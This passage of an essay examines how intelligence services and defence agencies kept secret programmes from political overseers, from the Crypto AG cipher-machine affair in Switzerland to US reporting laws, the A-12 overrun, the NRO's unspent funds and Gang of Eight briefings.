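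The scrambled messages can look equally random in both cases, so a customer who examines only the output may notice nothing. A third country that intercepts the messages also faces 2⁸⁰ possible keys until it learns the rule or works it out. The Venona project's codebreakers had relied on a Soviet printing mistake, but the owners of a cipher company could have their engineers build in a weakness deliberately.

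### What the police could not find out

The Swiss authorities first heard in 1977 that German and American intelligence owned Crypto AG and had it put weaknesses into machines for export. The company's former head of research and development told the federal police, whom he approached through senior army officers he knew from his military service. The police asked the army's signals office to investigate, but the office did not get access to a suitable machine until 1982. A year later it reported that it could neither prove nor rule out tampering, though the machine's circuits did not match the description in the manual. The head of the federal police had already shelved the idea of a criminal investigation in 1980, and the signals office turned to checking the machines Switzerland itself used.

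The allegation resurfaced when journalists took up the story of Hans Bühler, a Crypto AG sales engineer whom Iran had jailed for nine months and accused of spying. He had come home in January 1993, and the company had ended his employment that spring. In 1994 the federal police questioned him again, along with 20 other current or former employees and board members. Only two of those questioned could describe any alleged tampering, and the others had only heard rumours. The police traced the company's ownership to a Liechtenstein foundation with West German capital, but admitted in their final report of May 1995 that they had not identified the real owners.

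Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known since the autumn of 1993 that other countries' intelligence services were behind Crypto AG, but it told the police that it had no indication of this.

### What the intelligence service learned

The service also learned that Crypto AG exported weak machines, and it decided to break their encryption itself. It collected technical details of the ciphers, which are the equivalent of the secret rule in the example. It also collected customer lists, which showed whose messages it might be able to read. Swiss specialists could use the same knowledge to look for weaknesses in machines that Switzerland had bought.

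At first the service was secretly gathering information about a company in Switzerland. In 2001 it left the army and became a civilian office under Hans Wegmüller. According to the GPDel, it secured its access after that only because the American services agreed to share the information. To supply the service with messages to decrypt, an army unit intercepted shortwave radio and, from 2000, built up a system called Onyx to intercept satellite links. The inspectors knew of specific cases in which the decryption had greatly benefited the Swiss authorities and the army, but they did not publish any.

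Only the head of the service and one or two colleagues knew about the access at any one time. Fred Schreier, who led the service through most of the 1990s, did not tell his military superiors. Foreign governments were better informed. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), an English translation of the inspectors' summary with a commentary, notes that Denmark, Sweden, Germany, the Netherlands and France exchanged details of the weakened Crypto AG ciphers in an alliance called Maximator, which did not include Switzerland.

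Wegmüller was willing to discuss unsafe ciphers with his minister when Switzerland was the victim. Samuel Schmid, the defence minister from 2001 to 2008, kept handwritten notes of their talks, in which the security of federal cipher machines came up repeatedly. The service also kept Schmid informed when it emerged that a different Swiss company had sold insecure machines to the government and two large firms. The broadcaster SRF later identified that company as Omnisec and reported that its customers had included the intelligence services. The subject was therefore not too technical for a minister, and the service evidently trusted Schmid with one embarrassing secret about ciphers. However, the inspectors found no sign that Wegmüller ever told him who controlled Crypto AG.

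### Whether the law allowed it

In 1993 no statute specifically governed the army's foreign intelligence service. A 1995 military law gave the service the broad task of collecting information relevant to Swiss security about foreign countries. The GPDel judged that studying Crypto AG's ciphers was compatible with this task as long as the purpose was to read foreign authorities' messages. The service was not entitled to collect other information about the company or its employees, but it sometimes did.

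The intelligence service also had no right to keep its knowledge from the police. The inspectors found that it had put its own intelligence gathering and undisturbed relations with the Americans ahead of a criminal investigation, a choice they believed only politicians could make.

The GPDel treated the work after 2002 as cooperation between two intelligence services rather than spying on a company, because the Americans had by then agreed to share the technical details. Rules in force since 2001 required the Federal Council, the seven-member Swiss cabinet, to approve regular contacts with foreign services. The American service had been on the approved list from the start, so the GPDel considered the cooperation lawful. When federal prosecutors closed a related case in December 2020, they too found a sufficient legal basis from 2002.

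The service's leaders maintained that they were not cooperating with the Americans, which gave them an excuse not to inform the minister. The inspectors rejected this argument because the Swiss could not have had the information without American consent.

The finding that the cooperation was lawful is weak evidence of political control. The Federal Council had approved contacts with a foreign partner without knowing about the partnership's most sensitive activity. The inspectors acknowledged that the operation had gone ahead without the approval of the responsible political authority.

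### Why the cabinet heard only in 2019

In 2010 the government merged the foreign and domestic intelligence services. The new director, Markus Seiler, learned that year that weak Crypto AG machines existed and heard at least something about the American connection. In 2017 he also learned how his own service had been able to exploit them and what it might do now. He refused to accept a written note about it. His deputy, Paul Zinniker, who had led the old foreign service and knew the secret, supported him. Seiler's refusal resembles the deniability that the CIA arranged for presidents, but Seiler was protecting himself, because he would have had to show the note to his minister.

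Jean-Philippe Gaudin, who took over as director in 2018, heard much the same information in the spring of 2019 and thought the service had to act. He ordered a written assessment in mid-June, before the service learned toward the end of that month that American and German journalists were investigating Crypto AG. Their investigation then hurried him along. On 19 August he told the defence minister, Viola Amherd, that the company had worked with foreign intelligence services. Handwritten notes of the meeting record that the Swiss service had also been able to use the machines' weaknesses. Amherd informed the Federal Council on 6 November.

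Even then the cabinet received only part of the information. The assessment, finished in mid-September, contained everything needed to understand the Swiss role, but the service treated it as an internal paper and Amherd did not see it until February 2020. In November 2019 she told the cabinet in a note that the Swiss services had never taken part directly in the foreign operation and had only benefited indirectly. On 25 November Gaudin told the parliamentary delegation that the events belonged to the Cold War and had no connection with the present.

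On 11 December officials found eight boxes of files on Crypto AG in a converted army bunker, a month after the service first received hints that more files existed. The defence department mentioned the find to the Federal Council, but also said that official documents hardly existed or could not be found. The Council concluded that the question was historical and appointed Oberholzer to research it. He received neither the bunker files nor the CIA's internal history of the operation, which the Swiss service had held since October. In February 2020, after journalists published parts of that history, the delegation took over his inquiry.

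Fear of leaks can explain why Schreier told so few people in 1993, when a careless remark might have ended the American operation. It does not explain why the service withheld its assessment from its own minister while preparing for press coverage. The GPDel attributed the poor information that autumn partly to a wish to protect the service and the minister.

### Which ministers may have known earlier

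The inspectors found that neither the old service nor the merged one had informed any defence minister before Amherd. But a minister could have learned the secret from someone else, and the main dispute concerns Kaspar Villiger, defence minister from 1989 to 1995.

According to the CIA's history, *MINERVA*, Villiger learned who owned Crypto AG from Georg Stucky, a member of parliament who also sat on the company's board. The history and other files indicate that the company's managers had told Stucky in the spring of 1994. In May 2020, Stucky told the inspectors in a message that he had not known he was working for a company owned by American intelligence. Swissinfo reported that Villiger at first vehemently denied any knowledge and called the CIA documents "not correct". He later told the inspectors that he assumed he had talked to Stucky about the company during the Bühler affair, but did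 not remember hearing about its owners or the intelligence operation.

*MINERVA* is better evidence about Stucky than about Villiger. The managers knew at first hand whom they had told, but they probably depended on Stucky for what he said to Villiger. *MINERVA* also contains demonstrable mistakes about Switzerland. On the other side, an intelligence note from March 1994 did not tell Villiger who the owners were, although Schreier knew. Villiger was worried enough to ask army specialists whether Switzerland's own machines were safe. The note proves that his intelligence service misled him, but it cannot rule out a later conversation with Stucky, who supposedly learned the secret at about the same time. The GPDel could not establish whether the two men had discussed the ownership, and its summary relies on Villiger's own word that he did not learn the truth another way.

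The case against Arnold Koller, the justice minister, is weaker. Press reports in 2020 cited documents showing that he had known about the police investigation and about contact between a Crypto AG board member and Villiger. He could have known about both without knowing what the police had failed to discover. He seems to have been trying to find out who owned the company. In May 1994 his ministry's most senior official pressed Stucky to help clarify the ownership. A year later Koller sent Villiger the final police report and suggested that it might be useful in a talk with Stucky.

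Two other ministers, Jean-Pascal Delamuraz and Flavio Cotti, received letters from a man who had worked for the company's sales operation in Iran. The Iranians had arrested him along with Bühler. He wrote that he had sold "Swiss made" machines that were used for espionage. The letters show that the accusation reached both ministers, but newspapers were also reporting it at the time.

These ministers knew that information about the company's ownership was being kept from them (a "shallow" secret, in Pozen's terms), but they did not suspect that the Swiss service was itself using the machines (a "deep" secret).

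### Shared responsibility or a small circle

The GPDel concluded that the Swiss authorities shared responsibility for Crypto AG's activities, because the Swiss and American services had acted by mutual agreement. It added that the Americans must have realized that Swiss knowledge of their operation helped protect it. Gaudin told the inspectors that the Americans had expected later heads of the Swiss service to learn of the cooperation. They had apparently assumed that the handover would be more orderly than it was.

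The Federal Council (Bundesrat) responded on 26 May 2021 in *Fall Crypto AG*. Ministers agreed that the work had been lawful and useful and that the service should have informed them, but they did not accept that weak supervision was to blame. The rules already required the service to report to the defence minister every year on all its operations and human sources. The ministers wrote that the problem was a small group of employees who had intended to keep the operation secret and remove it from political control. They also denied any breach of the 1907 Hague Convention on neutrality and noted that foreign governments had hardly reacted.

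The reply does not address the finding of shared responsibility. A state is responsible for what its intelligence service does, even if ministers can fairly refuse personal blame for something officials hid from them. A foreign customer whose messages the Swiss had read would not care which Swiss officials knew. If ministers' ignorance removed the state's responsibility, every government would have a reason not to ask what its intelligence service was doing.

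The inspectors wanted the defence minister's office to be able to gather facts independently in an intelligence affair. The Federal Council rejected this because it considered the rules for controlling the intelligence service already clear. It also argued against a proposal for a special cabinet committee, saying that new bodies would not help if the service kept information to itself. But the risk that the service will withhold information is a reason to give the minister some means of checking it. In the autumn of 2019 Amherd wanted information and was legally entitled to it, but she knew only what the service chose to tell her.

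The parliamentary delegation had also missed a clue. In 2007 it received a fact sheet stating that many manufacturers put weaknesses into cipher machines for certain customers, that American and allied intelligence services were behind the practice, and that countries such as Switzerland could benefit. The delegation held another hearing on cryptology in 2009, but it discussed the security of Switzerland's own machines, and nobody told the delegation that Swiss companies were involved in the practice. The delegation was therefore partly judging a failure of its own oversight.

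The secrecy also confused the government's response. In February 2020 the economics ministry's trade office filed a criminal complaint over Crypto AG's past exports, based largely on press reports, and police seized almost 400 machines from two successor companies. The trade office did not know that the Swiss intelligence service had been using such exports with American consent. The Federal Council knew this when it authorised the prosecution on 19 June, because the GPDel had sent it the central facts three weeks earlier. The GPDel accused ministers of leaving a political problem to the courts, which the ministers denied. Prosecutors dropped the case that December, and the trade office approved the companies' pending exports.

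When the Federal Council wrote its reply in 2021, it had not read Oberholzer's secret report. The delegation had offered to show the report only to the defence minister. The Council declined unless all its members, the federal chancellor and the intelligence director could read it too.

### What the government changed

The inspectors made twelve recommendations. According to the Swiss Parliament's oversight report for 2023, the Federal Council agreed to carry out eight, rejected two and considered one already in place. The remaining recommendation, to stop the criminal case, had lapsed when the prosecutors closed the case.

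The recommendation that most directly addressed the original failure was that the defence department should inform the Federal Council whenever the service and a foreign partner work through a Swiss company. The Federal Council preferred to use an operation's political importance as the test, because it thought a company's involvement was only one sign of that importance. By 2023 the department intended to consult the cabinet's security committee about important operations, and planned to put the criteria into the next revision of the intelligence law. The Federal Council's test covers more cases, but it relies on the service to recognise which operations are important, and Seiler and Zinniker had decided that the cipher-machine operation needed no further action.

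Other changes make it harder to lose or hide the records. The delegation now receives the secret notes on intelligence matters that go to the Federal Council. The intelligence service has listed its predecessors' surviving operational files and handed them to the federal archives, which also received Schmid's notebooks. The inspection had depended on luck for its records, because the military intelligence service had systematically destroyed files for years. The Crypto AG papers probably survived in part because Wegmüller, who kept the secret from his minister, ordered his staff in 2001 to stop destroying files.

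The inspectors also wanted the government not to buy encryption from foreign suppliers. The Bundesrat pointed out that officials used iPhones and that Switzerland could not inspect Apple, so it accepted the rule only for sensitive uses and as far as possible. In July 2023 the state-owned arms company RUAG took over CyOne Security, the successor to Crypto AG that supplied the Swiss authorities. The delegation ended its follow-up the next month.

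## Secret American programmes and the laws that require reporting them, since 1946

The United States Congress has trusted new oversight rules more than the Swiss government did. Since 1946 it has passed a series of laws requiring officials to report secret programmes, usually after learning about one too late.

### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

In 1944 seven members of Congress helped to hide the cost of the atomic bomb from the rest. After the war Congress wanted a permanent right to know. One stated purpose of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 was to "enable the Congress to be currently informed" so that it could pass further laws. The act put the civilian Atomic Energy Commission in charge of atomic energy and created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with eighteen members from both chambers, to oversee it. The commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed".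 The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* points out that this duty had the force of law because Congress put it in a statute instead of a resolution.

Nearly every bill on atomic energy went to this committee, which could also use the commission's staff and files. It had about twenty employees, at a time when most committees could hire ten. If the House and Senate disagreed about one of its bills, committee members negotiated the compromise. In 1954 Congress also required the Defense Department to inform the committee about the department's atomic work, and allowed the committee to classify documents itself.

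The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy learned far more than other legislators did. Senator Stuart Symington served on the Armed Services Committee for eighteen years without finding out how many atomic weapons the military had. The military also refused to tell his Foreign Relations subcommittee where it kept them overseas. He learned both only after joining the joint committee in 1971. By then the joint committee was keeping this information from the rest of Congress, and much of its influence depended on knowing things that other members did not.

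Critics charged that the committee promoted the programmes it was supposed to oversee. Harold Green and Allen Rosenthal, who studied it in 1961, thought its essence was a "positive sense of mission", because its members shared the aim of developing nuclear power. In its early years it usually defended the commission against other critics in Congress, and it once kept the Senate sitting until dawn to save a budget compromise the commission could accept. One admirer credited it with the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb. Power Magazine calls the arrangement an "atomic autocracy".

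The committee quarrelled sharply with the executive branch between 1955 and 1958, when it was pressing for civilian reactors to be built faster. Overseers who want a programme to grow are more likely to ask why it is late than whether the country needs it.

Congress abolished the committee in 1977 and transferred the right to be informed to its ordinary committees. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission suggested the abolished committee as a model for overseeing intelligence, but Congress did not follow the suggestion.

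### The CIA's shellfish toxin

The joint committee's remit did not cover the CIA's poisons. In November 1969 and February 1970 President Richard Nixon ordered American biological weapons and toxins destroyed. The CIA had a small stock of its own, which the Army kept at Fort Detrick, Maryland. According to Time's *Of Dart Guns and Poisons*, CIA chemist Nathan Gordon moved the toxin to an agency storeroom in Washington. The storeroom already held other poisons that the agency considered exempt from Nixon's order because it did not intend them as general weapons of war.

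The agency rediscovered the stock in 1975, after officials came across records of the project and wanted to know what had happened to the poisons. According to the CIA, people who knew the project believed the stock was gone, but nobody could find a document to confirm it. A search of the laboratory stores found about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, enough to kill thousands of people, and 8 milligrams of cobra venom.

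A Senate committee under Frank Church of Idaho held three days of hearings that September, published as *Intelligence Activities* (1976). William Colby, the CIA director, handed Church a pistol that could fire a poisoned dart almost silently up to 250 feet. Colby said he knew of no case of such weapons being used but could not rule it out, because the agency had kept few records so that only a handful of officials would know about the project.

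The hearings did not clearly establish who had decided to keep the toxin. Gordon testified that nobody had told him that the director or the deputy director for plans had ordered it destroyed. Richard Helms, the director in 1970, called the episode "an aberration". Gordon also remembered accepting only 5 grams, so either he did not know what was in his storeroom or some of the Army's toxin had come along with the CIA's.

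A Pentagon witness told the committee that Fort Detrick's laboratories had been ordered in early 1970 to list their biological agents and, later, their toxins. These orders should have revealed the shellfish toxin, but they went to the Army's laboratories, and apparently nobody made the CIA submit a list. The quantity was tiny compared with the Soviet biological programme, and there is no sign of a plot by the agency's leaders. Even so, a mid-level official had in effect exempted the CIA from a presidential order, and for five years neither Nixon nor his successor, Gerald Ford, had any easy way of finding out.

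### The intelligence committees

Congress had begun to tighten the rules before the toxin was discovered. The Hughes–Ryan Amendment of December 1974 allowed the CIA to carry out a covert operation abroad only if the president found it important to national security and reported it to the relevant committees. The amendment would not have exposed the toxin, because it covered only operations abroad and the toxin was stored in Washington.

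After the investigations of 1975 and 1976, the Senate and then the House created permanent intelligence committees. The National Reconnaissance Office's *Management of the National Reconnaissance Program*, an official history, reports that the CIA gave Congress 188 substantive briefings in 1975 and 420 in 1979. It also quotes Robert Gates, who later became CIA director. He thought Congress had always had the means to oversee intelligence and that "what was missing was an interest in using it".

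The Intelligence Oversight Act of 1980 required intelligence agencies to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of all their activities, including significant ones they were planning. The phrase came from the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. In extraordinary circumstances, however, the president could limit advance notice of a covert operation to the Gang of Eight: the leaders of both parties in each chamber and the senior member from each party on each intelligence committee.

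In January 1986, President Ronald Reagan approved secret arms sales to Iran and ordered the CIA director not to report them to Congress, not even to the eight leaders who could be notified in place of the full intelligence committees. Congress learned of the sales from the press that November. A 1991 law now requires the president to approve each covert action in writing and forbids approval after the fact.

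### The special access statute and its waiver

Secret weapons programmes come under a different law, Section 119 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, which Congress passed in December 1987. It requires the defence secretary to report each year on every special access programme, giving a short description, its main milestones, its cost so far and its probable total cost. In a second annual report, the secretary must justify each new programme and name any existing ones that resemble it. Both reports go to the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers and to the appropriations subcommittees on defence.

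The secretary may leave information out of a report if including it would harm national security, but must then give the information, and the reason for withholding it, to the chair and the senior opposition member of each committee. There are three committees in each chamber, so at most twelve people receive it.

In November 1990 Congress barred the Pentagon from starting a special access programme until thirty days after notifying the committees. The waiver does not mention this notice, so the law, read literally, requires the Pentagon to notify the full committees before starting even the most secret programme, though it does not specify how much the notice must tell them.

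According to the Congressional Research Service (1989), Congress also required regular cost reports on three expensive secret weapons: the B-2 bomber, a cruise missile and the Advanced Tactical Aircraft, a Navy bomber later called the A-12. The A-12 is therefore a test of whether a legal duty to report is enough to alert Congress to a programme's problems early.

### The A-12 and Defense Secretary Cheney

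The A-12 was a radar-evading attack aircraft for carriers. In January 1988 the Navy hired McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics to develop it, with a first flight due in June 1990. The contract set a target price of $4.38 billion and a ceiling of $4.78 billion, and the companies had to pay any costs above the ceiling.

The government paid 80 percent of the companies' allowable costs each month and would reduce the payments if it expected the contract to exceed the ceiling. The companies therefore had good reason to forecast a cost below the ceiling. Auditors later found $227 million in overpayments, mostly because the companies had based their bills on unacceptable forecasts.

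Cost analysts can often spot an overrun early by comparing the planned cost of finished work with its actual cost. If a company has spent $2.5 billion on finished work that was budgeted at $2 billion, it is getting 80 cents' worth of planned work for each dollar. At that rate, a job budgeted at $4 billion will cost $4 billion divided by 0.8, or $5 billion.

In July 1989 a Navy analyst calculated that the A-12 could exceed its cost ceiling by about $200 million. Captain Lawrence Elberfeld, the programme manager, gave his superiors a lower figure. In a draft budget paper that October, the Pentagon comptroller's office projected a $500 million overrun and a year's delay. Officials withdrew the paper after the Navy secretary and John Betti, the Pentagon's head of procurement, disagreed with the projection.

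Wayne Abba, who worked in the Pentagon office that specialised in contract costs, writes in *The A-12 Cost Overrun* (2026) that the office routinely reviewed large contracts but could not review the A-12 contract because it was classified. In December 1989 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney ordered a review of four major aircraft programmes, and on 26 March 1990 the office got access to the figures. Within a day or two its head, Gary Christle, reported that the contract would exceed its ceiling by at least $1 billion.

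Cheney was present when officials mentioned the problem. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991), one of them told him on 28 March that costs could go "a few hundred million over ceiling", and on 5 April put the figure at $1 billion. Betti did not press the point because he regarded Christle as a "new kid on the block" on the A-12. He telephoned the contractors instead. General Dynamics thought the overrun might be $100–300 million, which the companies could absorb, and McDonnell Douglas expected none. On 26 April Cheney told Congress that the A-12 would fly by early 1991 and that its development would stay within the contract.

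Eight days later the contractors admitted to Elberfeld that they would very probably exceed the ceiling. He wanted to brief Gerald Cann, the assistant secretary in charge of Navy procurement, frankly. Elberfeld's superior, Rear Admiral John Calvert, refused to take Cann a problem without a solution, because Cann might then impose "a solution I may not like". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down* (1991) says Elberfeld cut his briefing to two pages, then to one, and finally left it behind. At the meeting with Cann about buying the first production aircraft, he said nothing. On 31 May the Navy ordered six of them for $1.2 billion. The contractors disclosed the overrun the next day.

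Cheney cancelled the aircraft in January 1991, saying that nobody could tell him how much more it would cost. By then, according to the GAO, the contractors estimated that finishing development would cost $5.4 billion, and the Navy estimated $7.5 billion. Pentagon cost analysts outside the Navy put the total at $10.6 billion, including the government's own costs. Betti had resigned in December, and the Navy had removed three officers from their posts.

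The Navy's inquiry, which the inspector general endorsed, concluded that the existing controls could have revealed the problems if people had used them properly. The inspector general found no evidence that anyone in the defense secretary's office had deliberately suppressed Christle's estimate. These findings suggest that Cheney was misled mainly by optimism and ambition. Calvert's silence toward Cann, for example, had nothing to do with classification.

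But secrecy made it easier to ignore the warnings. Christle's office could not see the figures for more than two years because of it, and Betti then discounted Christle's estimate because Christle was new to the figures. In January 1990 other Pentagon analysts had to hand over their notes when they left a General Dynamics plant, and the company lost one set. The company later decided that the notes had contained nothing classified. The inspector general questioned any procedure that gave a contractor control over the notes of the officials checking its work. Aviation Week (1990) reported that both official inquiries cited cases in which the special access rules had hindered oversight.

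Abba admired both Christle and Betti, and first wrote the account as a student paper in 1991. His loyalties may bias his judgement of who was to blame, but the inspector general's report confirms the dates. The reports to Congress could not have revealed much more than the Navy told Cheney, because they depended on the same programme office.

### The satellite agency's unspent billions

The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) builds and operates American spy satellites, and the government did not acknowledge its existence until 1992. In 1994 the chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, Dennis DeConcini, accused the NRO of failing to brief the committee properly on the size and cost of its new headquarters near Washington. The contractor Rockwell had put up the building under its own name to hide who would use it, and the final cost was about $310 million. The NRO says in its official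 history that it told the committee about the project in 1990 and warned in 1992 that the building would probably be larger than planned, so the committee may have had the facts without recognising the project's full scale.

In September 1995 the Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that the NRO had accumulated more than $1 billion in unspent funds without telling its supervisors at the Pentagon and the CIA or its overseers in Congress. Members of both chambers had complained about the agency's finances in June, and John Deutch, the CIA director, had ordered an inquiry. Aviation Week's *Depletion of NRO's budget may have gone too far, Kaminski says* later put the total at $3.8 billion.

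Officials called this money forward funding, meaning that the NRO had received it before its programmes needed it. Congress could see how much the agency asked for each year but evidently not how much was left over from earlier years. In Aviation Week's *NRO Lost Track Of $4 Billion*, a senior official blamed arcane accounting and said the agency itself had not known the money was there.

The Department of Defense and CIA Inspectors General's *Joint Inspection of the National Reconnaissance Office* (1996) gives some support to that explanation, though it also suits the agency, since confusion is easier to forgive than concealment. The inspectors left the unspent funds to a separate audit, but they found that the agency had a vague charter, no proper system for tracking its property and an ineffective inspector general. The agency had grown out of separate, sometimes competing, programme offices,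 and each may have kept its own reserve without anyone adding up the total.

The NRO may have hidden its surplus by accident, unlike Captain Lohmann in Weimar Germany, who hid a fund from his superiors on purpose. The effect was similar, because Congress kept voting new money for an agency that already had billions to spare. Once the surplus was known, the Pentagon took $820 million of it to pay for operations in Bosnia. The Pentagon's procurement chief, Paul Kaminski, later thought the cuts to the agency's budget might have gone too far.

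### President Trump and Russia's power grid

These laws are designed to inform Congress, on the assumption that the president already knows. In June 2019 David Sanger and Nicole Perlroth of the New York Times reported that American military hackers had placed potentially damaging software inside Russia's electric power grid. Two officials said they believed that nobody had briefed President Donald Trump on this in any detail. Pentagon and intelligence officials described a broad reluctance to discuss operations against Russia with him, because he might cancel them or mention them to foreign officials. In 2017 he had revealed secret intelligence to the Russian foreign minister.

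Trump called the article "a virtual act of treason" and said it was not true. He did not make clear whether he was denying the operation or that officials had kept it from him. The claim about briefings comes from anonymous officials, and the two who spoke about Trump's knowledge reported only what they believed. No document has confirmed their account.

The officials may not have broken any rule. A 2018 law treated secret military cyber operations as a normal military activity, and a presidential directive that year let the defense secretary approve many of them without asking the White House. Trump had therefore delegated the decision, much as Eisenhower had with nuclear weapons, though Eisenhower knew what he was delegating. If the report is accurate, the officials used Trump's general permission to avoid asking him about a particular operation that he might have refused.

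Congress may have been better informed than the president, because the defense secretary had to notify the armed services and appropriations committees in writing within 48 hours of a sensitive military cyber operation. It is unclear whether planting software for later use counted as such an operation.

### The rules in 2026

Under a 2016 law, the special access statute's requirement for both annual reports ended on 31 December 2021, according to a note in the official edition of the U.S. Code. The requirement still appears in the statute, whose text has not changed since 2001, according to a copy of the U.S. Code's *Special access programs* updated in August 2026. The Pentagon must still notify the committees thirty days before it starts a programme, and normally two weeks before it changes a programme's classification or makes secret details public. Unless another law requires it, the Pentagon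 no longer has to list the cost of every special access programme each year, though the committees can still demand the figures before they vote on the budget.

Congress requires an annual cost report on a less restricted group of secret programmes, those under "alternative compensatory control measures". According to PolicyRisk, a newer provision bars the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence from giving the committees less access to classified programmes than they had when Congress passed the defence act for 2022.

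The president can still limit a report on covert action to the Gang of Eight, but since 2010 has had to tell the other members of the intelligence committees that the briefing took place and describe its subject in general terms. After 180 days the president must either give them full access or explain again why not. Because the other members know that something is being withheld, it is, in Pozen's terms, a shallow secret for them rather than a deep one.

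### Are very small briefings worth having?

Supporters of small briefings worry about leaks like the one in 1976, when somebody gave a journalist the House's secret report on the intelligence agencies before a security review. Presidents may also be more willing to tell eight people than forty. But Reagan told none of the Gang of Eight about the Iran arms sales, although he could have limited the briefing to them.

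The case against small briefings is that members who receive them can do very little. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, attended a briefing on a secret programme to collect Americans' communications. In a handwritten letter to Cheney, by then vice president, he said that he could not consult staff or lawyers and felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse" the programme. He kept a sealed copy, and the public did not learn of his doubts until the programme leaked in 2005. The committee's Republican chairman, Pat Roberts, replied that senators have real power over the executive branch and that Rockefeller was pretending to be helpless.

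Roberts had a point, since a senator can delay a nomination or demand another meeting without revealing a secret. Cutting a programme's budget is harder, because it takes the votes of colleagues who may not know the programme exists. The administration could also claim afterwards that it had informed Congress.

The joint committee managed nuclear secrets for thirty years with eighteen members and a sizeable staff, so secrecy does not obviously require groups of eight or twelve without expert help. Its record also shows that well-informed members may become enthusiasts. The A-12 provides the strongest evidence against very small briefings, because a specialist found within a day or two what Cheney had missed in two meetings. A short operation, such as a raid, may be over before an analyst could learn anything useful, but a weapon that takes ten years to build leaves plenty of time to clear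 a few analysts and auditors. A waiver that excludes them from such a programme protects its managers at least as much as the secret.
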